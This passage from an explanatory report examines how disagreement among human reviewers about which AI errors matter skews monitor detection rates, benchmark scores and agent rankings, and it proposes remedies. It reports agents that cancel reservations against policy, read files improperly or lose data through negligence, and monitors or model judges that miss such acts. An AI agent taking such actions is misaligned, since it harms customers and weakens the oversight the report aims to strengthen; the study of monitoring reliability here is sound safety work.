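| A marks it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A leaves it | 50 | 910 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

A and B agree on 94% of the records. Chance would produce 88.6% agreement, so kappa is 0.47. A monitor then flags 50 records, including 36 of A's and 40 of B's.

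| Records that count as serious | Number | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by A | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Marked by B | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Marked by both | 30 | 26 to 30 | 87% to 100% |
| Marked by either | 90 | 46 to 50 | 51% to 56% |

The last two rows are ranges because the totals don't show exactly how many of the shared records the monitor flagged. That number must be at least 26, or the monitor would have needed more than 50 flags.

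A developer who hired only reviewer A could truthfully publish a detection rate of 90%. The usual confidence interval for 36 out of 40 is about 77% to 96%, well above reviewer B's 50%, because it accounts only for chance in which records were sampled. A published detection rate therefore means little unless readers know who labelled the records and how the developer combined their labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI judges, not reporting which annotators supplied the reference labels creates an uncertainty about as large as the reported effect.

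### Critiques and trivial complaints

OpenAI met this problem when it trained CriticGPT, a model that pointed out problems in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compare a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that only raises two minor quibbles. Instead of leaving contractors to weigh everything in one score, they asked separate questions about each critique:

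- Did it catch a particular known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- How good was it overall?

Contractors had inserted and described most of the known bugs themselves. They agreed much more on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or missed something severe. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, though less often when they had a description of an inserted bug.

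One task asked for a function that opens files only inside a given folder. CriticGPT found a real security hole in which a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also objected that the function could only read files. McAleese and colleagues comment that it overstated the severity of its other points. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more nitpicks and invented problems. The researchers could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would help annotators most.

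Annotators sometimes seem to disagree about how severe an error is when one of them didn't notice it. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critique identified a problem and a person reviewed the answer with its help, 24% of the reviews found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures cover different selections of answers, and a critique can also persuade a reviewer that a small problem is a large one.

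More recent evidence comes from peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate criticisms that human reviewers and AI models had written of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. When both considered a criticism correct, the researchers also compared how significant each scientist had rated it on a three-level scale.

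| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Raw agreement and AC1 suggest that significance is much harder to agree on than correctness, but kappa doesn't. The scientists called most criticisms correct, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement on correctness. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist called incorrect, both called only 36 incorrect. An overseer who mainly wants to find the bad criticisms would see substantial disagreement on both correctness and significance.

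### Omissions and degrees of harm

People don't always find the same errors in the first place. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in one set of summaries. The totals alone would make them look consistent, but the overlap was small. F1 between the two people ranged from 0.11 to 0.34 across the paper's comparisons.

Omissions are harder still, because annotators have no sentence to mark. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built software that searches hospital notes for important facts missing from an AI-written summary. It learned which facts are important from summaries that doctors had written. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 of its suggestions and 250 from a system that used a language model to judge importance.

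| Source of the suggestions | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 141 (56%) | 71 (28%) |
| Language model | 83 (33%) | 17 (7%) |

Kappa was roughly 0.43 for the first set and 0.18 for the second. OmitEHR's share of useful suggestions doubles if one clinician's approval is enough, but OmitEHR beats the language model under either rule. Disagreement can therefore change a system's score a lot without changing which system scores higher, if the gap between them is wide.

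Raters also disagree about how severe an error is. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), raters graded the likely clinical consequences of wrong answers to radiology questions as low, moderate or high. They agreed 55% of the time, compared with about a third for random guesses. The disagreements may often be small. When a clinician regraded 20 facts missing from AI-written notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, six grades differed from the models' grades, none by more than one step.

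High agreement on harm can also depend on a generous definition of agreement. *First, do NOHARM* had three physicians rate each possible medical action on a nine-point scale, and reports 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings count as concordant if they fall within three neighbouring points. A 7 means that leaving out the action would do mild harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 9 severe harm. Three physicians who chose 7, 8 and 9 would count as concordant even though each chose a different level of severity. The 95.5% mostly shows that physicians agreed on whether to take the action.

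The researchers call judgements of severe harm "inherently noisy", and count an error as severe only if all three physicians rate it that way. Otherwise they lower its rating by one level, which reduces its weight in the score. This prevents a single alarmist physician from making an error count as severe, but it also means that a lenient one can overrule two colleagues. If each physician independently had an 80% chance of calling an error severe, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

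### Misconduct by AI agents

Annotators can agree closely on whether an agent did something it shouldn't have. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled 2,264 actions by agents that operate computers as either aligned with the task or one of three kinds of misalignment. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, but they didn't have to say how much each misaligned action mattered.

Agreement was lower in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), which tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations.

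| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
| Was it right to change the customer's data, or to leave it alone? | 75% | 0.48 |
| Did the agent comply with company policy? | 65% | 0.32 |
| The same, after a new written rule | 74% | 0.31 |

Under the new rule, a conversation complies with policy if its final result does, even if the agent corrected a misstep along the way. This is a decision about which errors matter, and another company might want every misstep reported. The rule raised raw agreement but not kappa, because both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%.

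When violations are rare, kappa can fall to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a model judge and human annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on whether coding agents had read files improperly, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer kinds of violation. The paper attributes the low scores largely to rarity. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the same reason for low agreement between people who judged whether AI answers complied with written rules of behaviour. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because reviewers can agree on most records without agreeing on any of the violations they are meant to find. If one reviewer flags two records out of 100 and another flags a different one, raw agreement is 97% and kappa is about −0.01.

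Few figures exist on how much people agree about the severity of an agent's misconduct, and many projects have a language model grade it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a model to score errors from 0 to 10. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of real failures, had a second person inspect all 487 records, but that person could see the existing labels. This catches mistakes but doesn't measure whether two people would independently choose the same label.

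When overseers disagree about which errors matter, agreement between models can't settle the question. In Im's study, a model judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations. But it passed all 11 conversations in which human annotators had confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy.

### Effects on monitors and comparisons

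Suppose a third reviewer, C, marks exactly the same 40 records as A. The majority labels are then A's labels, and B's 50 additional records become training examples of harmless behaviour. If many of them show the agent opening files it doesn't need, a monitor trained on these labels will learn to ignore that. A monitor that reproduced every majority label would get a perfect score on a test based on those labels, but would find only 30 of B's 80 records, or 38%.

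Majority voting works much better when the disagreement comes from oversights. If three reviewers agree on what is serious but each misses 20% of serious records at random, a majority vote still catches 90% of them. So a developer needs to know why reviewers disagree before combining their labels. The methods for preserving disagreement in reward models could also be used for monitors.

Disagreement is especially troublesome when scores are close. Suppose reviewer A finds serious errors in 4.0% of one agent's records and 4.5% of another's, while reviewer B, who is stricter about other kinds of error, finds 8.0% and 7.0%. The reviewers prefer different agents. Testing more records would reduce the sampling error in these figures, but it wouldn't settle which reviewer to follow.

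Changing how errors are counted can shift a score by as much as the gap between two models. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists varied widely in which errors they flagged and how they classified them. A consensus review of the same AI-written reports raised the share without a critical error from 95.4% to 96.9%, so about a third of the reports labeled as having critical errors lost that label.

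A threshold has a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has models grade each run from 0 to 5 and defines the "misalignment rate" as the share of runs that score 3 or more. Grades up to 2 include negligence and higher grades mean an intentional violation, so an agent that was negligent on every run would have a misalignment rate of zero. That is reasonable for a measure of deliberate misconduct, but a customer who lost data through an agent's negligence might rank the agents differently.

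*STABLEVAL* (2026) tests whether a ranking depends on particular annotators by repeatedly drawing random subsets of them, ranking the agents again, and checking how often the order changes. But a stable ranking doesn't show that individual labels are reliable. *Whose Gold?* found large disagreements between groups of annotators on individual items, yet these hardly affected a ranking of six models, largely because the models were far apart.

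### Remedies

The most useful first step is to ask about facts and importance separately. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) uses a form that records whether an agent planned, attempted or completed a harmful act, who might be affected, what was at stake, and how severe the harm was. The form also includes a confidence score, which should depend on the evidence and not on the severity. If two overseers agree that the agent opened a patient's file, but one grades the harm 1 and the other grades it 3, they need to discuss privacy rather than investigate the log again.

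Asking annotators separate questions doesn't remove every dispute. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had annotators label agents' thoughts and actions on separate scales, but still dropped four samples because more than one label was defensible. An overseer should keep such cases.

Written severity scales help most when each level has a consequence people can check. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a clear flaw in a test scores 2, or 3 if it changes whether agents pass or fail. A level defined as "meaningful" risk leaves reviewers to decide what is meaningful. A written rule can also fail to improve agreement beyond chance, as Im's experience shows, so developers should measure its effect. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people's labels for astronomy questions had a kappa of only 0.17, and the paper proposes measuring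 human agreement before scoring any AI judge against the labels.

When annotators settle a disagreement, their decision can become a rule for similar cases. Im and the second annotator disagreed on 80 of 360 labels and settled them in a meeting, writing down a reason for each decision. One question was whether the agent should still carry out a request when the customer confirmed it but ended the conversation first. They decided that it should, and applied this to all seven such cases. They also kept their original labels. When Im compared the automatic evaluators using only the labels both annotators had independently agreed on, the main conclusions about correct handling and data changes held, but the order of the evaluators on policy compliance changed, so Im doesn't rank them on policy.

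Keeping each reviewer's labels also lets developers report results separately for each reviewer, as in the monitor example. This takes almost no extra work once the labels exist, but *Whose Gold?* found that two of the four datasets it examined had discarded the annotators' identities. With many reviewers, a developer could publish the range of detection rates and explain which missed errors account for the lowest one.

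Some split cases need a decision as well as a better statistic. A and B disagree on 60 of the 1,000 records. At ten minutes each, a senior person could review them all in ten hours. That person needs the authority to stop the agent or change the rules, because otherwise the review only adds a third vote. A busy system produces too many records for two people to read every one, but both could read the flagged records and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because the monitor may miss the errors that only one reviewer cares about.

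### Does safety need one firm standard?

There is a good argument for a single standard. A monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, and no company should let an agent delete customers' data because one reviewer in three considers it acceptable. People who build and use the agent also need to know the rules in advance. If every label is open to dispute, a developer under pressure to release a model could always find a reviewer who considers the model's errors minor.

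Detailed definitions can make a standard easier to apply consistently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three language models labelled conversations using the same written definitions and were unanimous more often than three human annotators in all three categories tested. The paper also notes that models can apply revised definitions immediately, while people need retraining.

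But a consistent standard can still be too strict and raise many false alarms. When Im gave a stronger model the company's policy, the model caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that the human annotators had judged entirely correct.

Overseers can follow one rule for action without all agreeing with it. For irreversible harm, one reviewer's concern could be enough to trigger an investigation. In the monitor example, that would mean investigating 90 records instead of the 40 that A marked. For minor errors, the company might require two reviewers to agree. The choice between these rules depends on how much harm a missed error would do compared with a false alarm.

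The company should still keep the labels of reviewers whom the rule overrides. If a serious leak later results from the kind of file access that only B marked, those labels will help the company find earlier cases and correct the rule.
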